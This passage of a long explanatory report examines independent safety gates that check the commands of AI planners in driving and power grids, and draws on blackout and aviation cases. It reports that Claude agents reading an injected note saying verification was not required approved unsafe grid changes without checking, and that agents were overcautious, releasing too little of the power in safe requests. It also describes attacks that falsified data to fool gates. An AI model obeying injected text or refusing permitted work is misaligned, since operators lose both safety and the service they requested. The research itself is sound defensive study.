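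The test used 200 short simulated routes, each run three times. The routes were in pairs with the same road and hazard, but one route in each pair used familiar objects and the other used unfamiliar ones.

| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
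| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The gate helped most where the network was weakest, and it made the car slower. The network seldom needed correcting on familiar routes, so the small loss there roughly measures the harm done by false rejections. The overall scores without the gate came from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than a fresh run, so a small part of the difference may have other causes.

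The gate also could not recover from a bad plan. In one case the network steered the car into the oncoming lane, where the gate's only safe command was to stop, so the car ran out of time.

An earlier test produced a much larger effect. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) checked each path from a learned planner for physical feasibility, traffic violations and likely collisions, and replaced any path that failed with the most similar one that passed. In simulations based on recorded city driving, collisions fell from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles, while instances of the car lagging well behind the recorded human driver rose from 214 to 277. Collisions stayed close to zero even with planners that had trained on far less data and crashed much more often without the check.

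The same system drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with a safety driver, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate, a car with the gate would have averaged 0.7 collisions over that distance, so the trial was too short to confirm the improvement. The simulations treated the recorded output of the car's perception system as the true scene, so they could not reveal a crash with something the sensors had missed.

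A car can reduce collisions just by slowing down, so fewer collisions don't necessarily show that a safety check works well. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) separates the effect of a check from that of slower driving. When the researchers removed a geometric collision test from their system, collisions on 36 simulated routes rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven changed by less than 0.2%. When they instead removed the part that rewards progress, collisions fell to 2, but the car finished only 15 routes instead of 22.

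### What developers say about independent checks

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a gate of this kind. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its generative model proposes. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars at scale and a "hard backstop" when a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

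The layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but it is based on AI, so the argument that a gate is simple enough to verify may not apply to it. It may also be less independent than its name suggests because, according to the 2025 post, the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. Neither post gives figures for how often the layer rejects a path or how often it is wrong.

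Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety requirements at its scale. Axios noted that stricter standards would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

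Some of Waymo's competitors also favor checks on driving AI. NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system alongside the end-to-end AI in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car that still needs a driver. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, builds fixed traffic rules into its system and expects that no company claiming to be end-to-end will stay that way in practice.

### Does RSS prevent crashes or assign blame?

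A car can obey RSS and still be in a crash, in which case the model's rules determine who was responsible. Critics suggested soon after RSS was published that its real purpose was to protect manufacturers from liability, and Mobileye's own statements gave them some reason to think so. In Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said that crashes involving self-driving cars were inevitable and that the industry needed a model that "clarifies the notion of blame". *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) likewise calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules exactly, and uses RSS to decide who was at fault in simulated crashes.

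Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called the liability charge a misunderstanding. Under RSS, a car with a green light may not hit a vehicle that is blocking the junction, even if that vehicle ran a red light. It may cross a solid line to escape a collision, provided that it doesn't cause another. It may not choose a lesser crash over a worse one, because it can't reliably judge which is worse. (The car that looks like the safer one to hit might have a baby in the back seat.)

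Shashua also reported that Mobileye had compared RSS with 37 crash types, which cover 99.4% of about six million crashes in a US government study, and found none where blame under RSS differed from common sense. This supports RSS as a way to assign blame, but it doesn't show how many of those crashes a car following the rules would have avoided. The rules require a car to escape other people's mistakes only when it can, and the proof covers only crashes that the car itself would cause.

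Counting every crash, whoever was at fault, would answer the objection more directly. Waymo (2026) does this for its own cars and reports that, over more than 220 million driverless miles, they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. That figure is for the whole system, including the sensors, the planner and the validation layer, so we can't tell from it how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

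## Power grids: simulating a switching or dispatch command before release

A power grid's gate has to be built on assumptions about other equipment, much as a driverless car's gate is built on assumptions about other drivers. Lightning, a falling tree or a faulty relay can take a line out of service without warning, so even if a command leaves every line within its limits, a single failure afterward could still cause serious trouble.

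Grid operators must always keep each line below its thermal limit, keep voltage within a safe range, and keep generation in balance with demand, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, and disconnecting it is often better than letting it do lasting damage. But its power then moves to the remaining lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada spread this way.

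### The N-1 rule

Grid operators guard against such cascades with the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. (*N* stands for all the components in service.) Suppose three equal parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, together carry 180 MW from a group of power plants to a city. An AI system proposes to open one line for maintenance.

| | Three lines in service | Two lines in service |
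|---|---|---|
| Load on each line | 60 MW | 90 MW |
| Load on each remaining line if one fails | 90 MW | 180 MW |
| Most the lines may carry in total under the N-1 rule | 200 MW | 100 MW |

The gate rejects the command because, although the two remaining lines would appear safe at 90 MW each, the failure of one would leave the other carrying all 180 MW. The gate could also change the plan by first moving 80 MW of generation to the city's side of the lines. That would reduce the total flow on the lines to 100 MW, and the crew could then take its line out of service.

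The same test would have changed the verdict in the line A example. The gate approved opening line A, which left 110 MW on line B and 70 MW on line C, because it checked only the state immediately after the action. If B and C were the only remaining routes, the failure of B would have put 180 MW on C, which is rated for 100 MW.

Control rooms already run software that applies the N-1 rule, a process called *contingency analysis*. The software starts from the present state of the grid, removes one component from the network model, calculates the new flows and voltages, and records any limits they violate. It then puts the component back and removes the next one. This produces a list of failures that the grid could not currently withstand. To screen a proposed command before release, an engineer would start the same software from the state that the command is expected to produce.

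A gate would also have to run the analysis for each command rather than at set intervals. These tools tend to run every five, ten or fifteen minutes, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US electricity research institute. If an operator takes several switching actions in quick succession, the grid moves away from the state that the last run examined and may be at high risk without the operator knowing.

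### Contests in which agents simulate before acting

RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, launched the "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning for grid control. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reviews the 2020 contest. Each agent had to keep a simulated grid running for a week. Every five minutes, it could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and could also adjust the output of power plants. The run ended if any customers lost power. In one of the two tracks, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times.

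Before committing to an action, an agent could simulate its effect on the grid's current state. Every top-ten team in both tracks had its agent do this. In the entries that used reinforcement learning, the learned part picked out promising actions, and the agent then simulated them and chose the best. Marot and colleagues wrote that the teams "did not totally trust" the learned decisions.

Simulation can work well without any learning. The runner-up in the second track, which tested agents on unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy, only simulated actions from an ordered list of 200, and scored 49.3 against the winner's 51.1. But simulating one action at a time didn't make the agents safe. An agent that completed every week would have scored at least 80, and nine of the 24 test weeks in the track with the opponent went unfinished. The simulator could not predict future demand or which line the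 opponent would disconnect next. An N-1 test would have covered the opponent's next move, at least if it disconnected a single line.

These agents also ran the simulations for their own use. The contest let an agent carry out an action even after the simulator had predicted an overload, so the simulations were only advisory.

### An agent with a shield

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a gate around a learned agent a *shield*. With a shield, the agent doesn't need to have learned the system's limits, and engineers don't need to retrain it when those limits change.

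In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik tested a shield in the contests' simulator. The main text describes the search for a corrective action discussed above. According to the appendix, however, the agent could only disconnect a single line or do nothing, and the shield replaced any rejected disconnection with doing nothing. The shield rejected an action if the simulator predicted that a line would exceed 98% of its rating one step later.

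Malik compared a basic agent with a two-level agent, whose upper level chooses broad goals for the grid's layout. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours of simulated time.

| | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average actions vetoed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small grid, after a line failure* | | | |
| Basic agent, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Basic agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
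| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| *Larger grid* | | | |
| Basic agent, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Two-level agent, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the shield tripled the basic agent's survival time, but lines still reached an average peak of 114% of their ratings. The shield blocked actions that would cause an overload, but its fallback was to do nothing, so it could not relieve an overload that the line failure had already caused.

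The two-level agent did much better, but the shield intervened only about once in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the proposer. Malik gives no result for the two-level agent without a shield in this test, so the shield's effect can't be separated from the proposer's. On the larger grid, the basic agent survived every run without a shield, and its lines were loaded about as heavily as those of the full system. The shield did reduce the two-level agent's peak loading on that grid from 98% to 87%.

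### TwinGridShield

Rafy designed TwinGridShield for language-model agents, which may read maintenance tickets, alarms and suppliers' documents before proposing a command. An attacker could plant an instruction in any of these. TwinGridShield checks what the command would do, without considering the text that led to it.

The agent can submit four types of command: change a generator's output to a given number of megawatts, open a given line, cut a given fraction of the demand at a given point, or do nothing. The gate checks the form of the command and then simulates it, as in the line A example. It calculates the flows with a *DC power flow*, a standard approximation that keeps the equations linear. The approximation treats the flow on a line as

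*f* = *b*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂),

where *b* measures how readily the line carries power, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the phase angles of the alternating voltage at its two ends. The software solves for the angles at which the power entering and leaving every point balances. (Three equal lines between the same two points have the same *b* and the same angles, which is why they shared the 180 MW equally.)

The predicted state must then meet four conditions:

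- the grid is still in one piece and the equations have a solution,
- no line carries more than its rating,
- every generator is within its minimum and maximum output, and
- the demand cut off, both in total and for critical customers, is within a set budget.

TwinGridShield releases the command only if its format is valid and the predicted state meets all four conditions. Otherwise it escalates the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It logs each decision with a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so if someone later alters an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches.

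Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside these limits if every command goes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model's predictions are exact. This follows because the gate releases a command only when the predicted state is within the limits, and an exact prediction matches the real state. Exact prediction is the hardest of the three conditions to meet.

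The experiments used a standard test grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. A random source, not a language model, proposed the actions. Rafy gave it an 84% chance of choosing a harmful action in each of 500 "attacked" trials and a 6% chance in each of 500 normal ones. The results therefore don't measure how easily an attacker could mislead a real agent. In the attacked trials, 421 proposals were harmful.

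| Check before release | Harmful actions released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format of the command | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check caught none of the harmful commands because all of them were well formed. The text filter recognised only two of the four simulated ways of planting an instruction. TwinGridShield released none of the harmful actions and blocked none of the harmless ones. Its checks took a median of 0.18 milliseconds each.

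The zero is less impressive than it looks because Rafy used the same model, grid data and limits to decide which actions were harmful as the gate used to decide which to release. Only a programming error could have made the gate fail. Rafy acknowledges this and relies mainly on a second experiment, in which the gate kept its original model but the grid used for scoring differed from it. In one version, the true demand at each point differed at random from the gate's figure by up to a set percentage. In the other, every line's true rating was lower than the gate's figure by that percentage.

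| Size of error | Unsafe approvals with wrong demand | Unsafe approvals with overstated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random errors in demand partly cancel out, while overstated ratings all err in the dangerous direction. A gate that believes a line can carry 100 MW will approve a load of 90 MW, which overloads the line if its true rating is 80. (An attacker who corrupted the measurements on purpose could do worse than random errors do.)

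A safety margin would guard against this particular mistake. If the gate treated every rating as 20% lower than its records show, it would catch all the overloads in the worst case Rafy tested. But it would also reject some harmless commands when the records were right. Rafy recommends margins but doesn't measure how many harmless commands they would block.

### What a check on line loadings leaves out

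TwinGridShield has no N-1 test. It would approve opening the line in the three-line example because 90 MW is below the 100 MW rating. Engineers could add the test by repeating the same calculation for each possible failure, but other omissions are harder to fix.

A DC power flow leaves out voltage, among other things, so it entirely omits the second of the three things that van der Sar and colleagues say operators must do. Alternating current involves *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. A surplus raises voltage and a shortage lowers it. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line does both, producing a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbing an amount that grows with the square of the current.

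Relieving a line can therefore raise the voltage. When one of the three lines is out of service, the other two carry 90 MW each, and the reactive power they absorb is proportional to 2 × 90², or 16,200. When the third line is reconnected, each line carries 60 MW, and the figure falls to 3 × 60², or 10,800. The reconnection cuts absorption by a third and increases production of reactive power by half, and both changes raise the voltage. A gate that checks only line loadings would treat the reconnection as pure improvement, because the load on each line falls.

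A power-flow calculation also omits the transition to the new state. It gives the flows after the grid has settled, but the grid may not settle. Generators in different regions can swing against each other as if connected by springs, and if the swings don't die down, equipment may disconnect before the grid reaches the approved state.

These checks can also miss harm that builds up slowly over a sequence of commands. Rafy's experiment tested one action at a time, and Malik's shield checked only one step ahead. Ten commands can each pass such a check and together use up the grid's margin.

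### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. No AI system was involved. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, in March 2026. The report calls the blackout the most severe on the European grid in more than 20 years and the first there to spread through high voltage. Earlier cascades had spread through overloaded lines.

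The half hour before the blackout is a good test of whether fixing one problem can worsen another. Power swings began at 12:03 and again at 12:19. The Spanish and French operators responded under a pre-agreed protocol by cutting Spain's exports to France and reconnecting transmission lines in Spain. (Bialek counts ten lines, while *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) gives eleven.) The swings also caused periods of low voltage, during which the Spanish operator disconnected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

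The swings died down, but all three measures tended to raise the voltage. Lower exports and extra lines reduced the load on each line, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, confirms that the measures damped the swings and "naturally" led to higher voltage, which stayed within the operating range.

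At about 12:32 the voltage began to climb. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large wind and solar plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so their absorption also fell and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Over the next 21 seconds, plants producing another 1,655 MW disconnected. Each loss reduced absorption further and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:24 the Iberian Peninsula had lost its last connection to France.

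The remedy for the swings therefore made the voltage problem worse. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from UKERC, a British energy research centre, reaches the same conclusion and advises other operators to look for unintended effects in their own standard procedures. This doesn't mean the remedy caused the blackout, because voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV) by 12:32 and ENTSO-E's panel found that several weaknesses had combined. For example, some conventional power plants gave less voltage support than the rules required, and operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand and ran out of time.

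A gate that checked line loadings would have approved the measures, since they generally reduced those loadings. The measures would probably have passed an N-1 test too. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the operators' calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure throughout the morning. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, said that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It has an interest in saying so, as Spain's regulator has since opened a probe into its conduct. But the N-1 rule does cover only one loss at a time, and here each loss brought on the next.

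Even a gate that calculated voltages might have let the measures through. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while the usual European maximum is 420 kV. Bialek points out that plants began to disconnect while the transmission voltage was still below 435 kV, so a gate that enforced the official limit would have found no violation. To predict the cascade, its network model would have needed the voltage at which each plant would actually disconnect, and the panel found that many plants' protection settings did not match the requirements. The model would also have needed to include rooftop solar systems, which the operators largely could not observe.

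The grid's last resort had a similar flaw. When the frequency fell, automatic systems cut off customers to match demand to generation. The systems worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of power rather than excess voltage. According to Bialek, cutting off customers again reduced the load on the lines and also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.

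Any check would have had difficulty keeping up with the switching. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a high-voltage direct-current link. A contingency analysis run every five minutes would have produced only two or three results in that period. EPRI found nothing in the public reports about which tools the Spanish control room had or whether they predicted the voltage rise.

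EPRI usually advises operators to wait after each action and observe its effect, but it accepts that they may not have time in an emergency. Rejecting the measures would also have been risky because the swings would have continued. EPRI asks why the operator did not instead start hydroelectric plants, which can often both damp swings and control voltage. (Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish power companies, paid for the review, and EPRI wrote it before seeing the panel's final report.) If starting hydroelectric plants was workable, a gate that could only approve or reject the proposed switching would not have identified that option.

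## When the AI system and the gate rely on the same false data

A gate can't catch an AI system's mistake if it makes the same one. Suppose the control-room database shows a line carrying 60 MW when it is carrying 100 MW. An AI system that reads the database may propose shifting another 30 MW onto the line, and a gate that reads the same database will approve the shift. The gate's approval adds no assurance, because both decisions depend on the same wrong number.

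Xia calls this a *shared-evidence failure*. It occurs when an attack or a mistake corrupts the data or records behind a decision, the gate approves the action because of it, and the action breaks the real system's limits. For example, wrong line ratings led TwinGridShield to approve harmful commands. Xia tested whether a gate with its own source of data could avoid such failures.

### A simulated grid with a hidden true state

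The experiment concerned a local distribution network with many solar power systems. Solar power raises the voltage on local lines, so the utility sometimes caps how much each system may feed into the grid. The proposer asked to raise some of those caps, and the gate had to decide whether any voltage would then be more than 5% above its nominal value.

Xia added 26 solar systems to a standard test network with 123 connection points. One simulation, hidden from the gates, served as the true grid. A separate network model, built from the utility's records, represented the operator's view. The gates relied on a few of the utility's own sensors, reports that the solar systems sent through internet services, demand forecasts, and records of how the network was wired.

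The 1,654 requests were designed to fall close to the voltage limit. About half would have left the highest voltage between 4% and 4.95% above nominal, just within the limit, and the rest would have raised it to 5.05% to 6.5% above nominal. The error rates are therefore much higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

The ordinary gate began with *state estimation*, which finds the grid state that best fits many imprecise measurements. It then used the network model to predict the voltages after the change. It also ran bad-data tests, which look for measurements that don't fit the rest. When no data had been falsified, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones.

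Xia then simulated an attacker who could falsify the solar systems' reports but not the utility's sensors. The ordinary gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests, but it would have rejected 99% of them with accurate data.

The bad-data tests failed because they can detect a false report only if other measurements contradict it, and a local network has few measurements that can. The demand forecasts were typically off by 30%, and the utility's sensors covered only a few points. The estimate therefore followed the solar reports closely, and small, coordinated changes to those reports shifted the estimate without creating much of a mismatch.

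### Independent readings that can overrule the estimate

Xia's alternative gate uses smart meter readings, which reach the utility through a channel the attacker doesn't control. The table compares this gate with other possible remedies.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| With a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
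| With a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar systems for fresh readings and looks for disagreement | 94% | 3% |
| Looks for disagreement between smart meters and the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the result from smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculates and also tries part of the change first | 3.1% | 22% |

Safety margins worked badly because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. Fresh readings from the solar systems did not help either, because the attacker could falsify those too.

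The smart meters made a large difference only when the gate used them to recalculate the result. The gate took the voltage a meter showed, added the rise that the network model predicted, and compared the total with the limit. If a request passes, the true voltage at that meter can exceed the limit by no more than the combined error in the meter reading and the predicted rise. The gate read the four meters where it predicted the largest rises. When Xia had it choose the points with the highest estimated voltages instead, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%, because false data could keep the gate from checking the points that mattered most.

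Recalculating from the meter readings worked far better than adding them to the state estimate. An engineer might try the second method first, because it uses all the evidence in one calculation. When Xia tuned both gates to reject the same share of safe requests, recalculating from the meters let through 8.4% of the unsafe ones, while adding the readings to the estimate let through 31.9%.

Suppose the nominal voltage is 240 volts, so the limit is 252, and the true voltage is 249. The requested change would add 4 volts, raising the true voltage to 253, but false reports have lowered the estimate to 247.5.

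| How the gate uses the meter reading | Starting voltage | Predicted voltage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 247.5 | 251.5 | Approve |
| Adds it to the state estimate | 247.7 | 251.7 | Approve |
| Starts from it | 249.0 | 253.0 | Reject |

State estimation treats the meter reading as one more measurement and computes a compromise among all of them. The false solar reports outnumber the meter readings and are nominally about as accurate, so the compromise stays close to the false reports. In Xia's tests, adding four meter readings typically corrected only 16% of the error, the figure used in the second row. Checking for disagreement would not reliably catch this attack either, because the 1.5-volt gap is only about twice the meter's typical error, and a test strict enough to flag it would also raise many false alarms.

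When Xia set the estimate in advance to give the solar reports very little weight, unsafe approvals fell sharply to 10.4%, close to the result from recalculating. But an operator would have to know which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled the reports from only one group of solar systems, this version of the estimate did better than recalculating because it still had genuine reports from the other groups.

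The independent check wrongly rejected more than a fifth of the safe requests, most of them very close to the limit. Without the trial step, it rejected 56% of safe requests within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit, but only 1% of those more than three-quarters of a point away. An operator could therefore use the check only for requests near the limit, which would also help because smart-meter readings take minutes to arrive.

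### Attacks on the new gate and errors in its records

The attacks so far were designed to fool the ordinary gate. When Xia designed attacks against the new gate, that gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. It had an independent reading of the present voltage, but still used the network model to predict how much the voltage would rise. That prediction depended partly on the solar systems' reports, so false reports could make the predicted rise too small.

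Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. In a fresh test with 143 unsafe requests, the new gate approved 20%, compared with 78% for the gate that added meter readings to its estimate. The requests it approved were mostly mild violations. Of the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point, it approved 1.7%. The test used a fixed set of attack methods, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

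Honest mistakes in the utility's records were also hard to catch. Distribution networks have three live conductors, called phases, and many solar systems connect to only one. If the records list a system on the wrong phase, the network model predicts the voltage rise on that phase instead of the correct one. The smart meters don't fully solve the problem because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on.

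When the phase records were wrong, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Recalculating from the meters cut this to 28%, and adding a trial step cut it to 12%. In the trial, the gate applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. A quarter was often too small for the difference to stand out from measurement noise. A larger trial would make the difference easier to detect but would also be more likely to exceed the limit itself.

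### Claude agents as proposers

To test whether an AI agent would notice that its data were wrong before proposing an action, Xia had three versions of Anthropic's Claude decide on requests. The agents could use the state estimate, the network model, smart-meter readings and a trial step. Each tool's output was labelled with its source, which showed that the meters were independent. Xia gave each model 50 cases with accurate data, 50 under attack (29 of them unsafe) and 50 with wrong phase records (23 unsafe).

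Xia expected the agents to fail much as the ordinary gate had, but they usually didn't. They read the meters in 89–100% of cases without being told to. The table shows how many unsafe requests led to a violation when the agent ran without a gate.

| Proposer | Attack (of 29) | Attack with injected note (of 29) | Wrong phase records (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 | 29 | 13 |
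| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After reading the injected note's claim that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without checking a meter. Sonnet read twelve meters before approving one unsafe request, but none was at the location where the network model predicted the largest rise.

When Xia put the independent gate behind the agents, seven of these eight violations disappeared. But the agents were also too cautious when the data was accurate. They released only 68–76% of the power in safe requests, mostly because they approved smaller increases than requested. The trusting script with the independent gate behind it released 96%.

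In a further study, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool they could call. In one version, they could submit a decision without using it. In the other, the grid carried out only changes the tool had approved. Each model handled 298 cases in each version, including 164 unsafe ones.

Making the tool compulsory did not reduce violations by either agent. Haiku had 10 when the tool was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14, differences small enough to be chance. The agents already used the optional tool in 93% (Haiku) and 100% (Sonnet) of cases, and nearly all their violations were changes that the tool had wrongly approved. A script that never called the tool caused 72 violations when it was optional and none when it was compulsory, but then it also got no power released. Making the tool compulsory therefore protects against a proposer that would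 otherwise skip it, but can't prevent violations caused by the tool's own mistakes.

The samples are too small to rank the models or show that an agent is safe without a gate. Across two versions of the attack without the note, the three models caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. Xia tested one family of models on one simulated network, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

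### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

False data can have the same effect without an attacker or a learned system. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

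MCAS was meant to bring the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It took the angle from a single sensor, and no gate compared the reading with anything else before the stabiliser moved. On the Indonesian aircraft, the sensor was a replacement that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated, according to the investigators' findings quoted by the FAA (2020).

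The pilots were the remaining check. They could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so the effects could add up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

The aircraft carried a second angle-of-attack sensor that could have exposed the error. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

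The new software uses both sensors. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It also lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and limits the movement so that the pilots can always counter it with the control column.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly and land safely with it turned off. If a function must work at all times, the FAA requires it to remain available after a single failure. A warning that two sensors disagree would not meet that requirement.

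The sensor was only part of the cause. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also cites faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight as causes. The FAA certified the largest model, the 737-10, in October 2026. It has what Boeing (2026) calls an "enhanced Angle-of-Attack system".

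### The 2003 blackout and the ignored phone calls

The software on the 737 MAX did not use the second sensor. In the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, people with accurate information telephoned the control room, but the operators did not act on it in time.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two failures of the tools that should have warned grid operators. One was at MISO, the organisation that oversaw grid reliability in the region. At about 12:15, its state estimation stopped producing a usable result because the software still listed a line as in service after it had gone out. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. When staff restarted them at about 14:40, the calculation failed again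 because the software had the wrong status for another line. The tools were fully working again by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

Xia's experiment produced a similar result. When the records showed the wrong status for a switch, the ordinary gate approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one until someone corrected the records. An error this large is easy to detect because the data don't fit together. At MISO, however, the analysis was only advisory, so the grid kept running when the analysis failed.

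The other failure was at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began. Its alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14 and gave no sign that it had. For over an hour, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was in good condition. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected.

AEP, a neighbouring utility, had its own equipment at the far end of one of the lines. At 14:32 it called to report that the line had briefly disconnected, which happened more than once before the line finally failed. A FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because it didn't match what FirstEnergy's tools showed. MISO, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own field staff also called. Like the smart-meter readings that Xia added to the state estimate, the calls were accurate but were given too little weight to correct the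 false picture.

A gate would not have stopped the trees from touching the lines, and it might also have missed the danger. The three lines failed at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so a check that compared loads with ratings would have found them all within their limits. Those ratings assumed a clearance that the trees had removed.

### Separate programs that fail on the same cases

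Independent data may not be enough if the proposer and the gate make the same mistakes in using it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the idea that software is more reliable when several teams write separate versions of the same program and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in a thousand cases should fail together once in a million.

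Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed in 323 cases, and one from California failed in all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. If the Californian program had been the gate for the Virginian one, its own calculation would have been wrong in all 323 cases where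 the gate was needed.

The shared mistakes did not come from errors in the specification. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one possible arrangement when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

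The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than one would calculate by assuming that they fail independently, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

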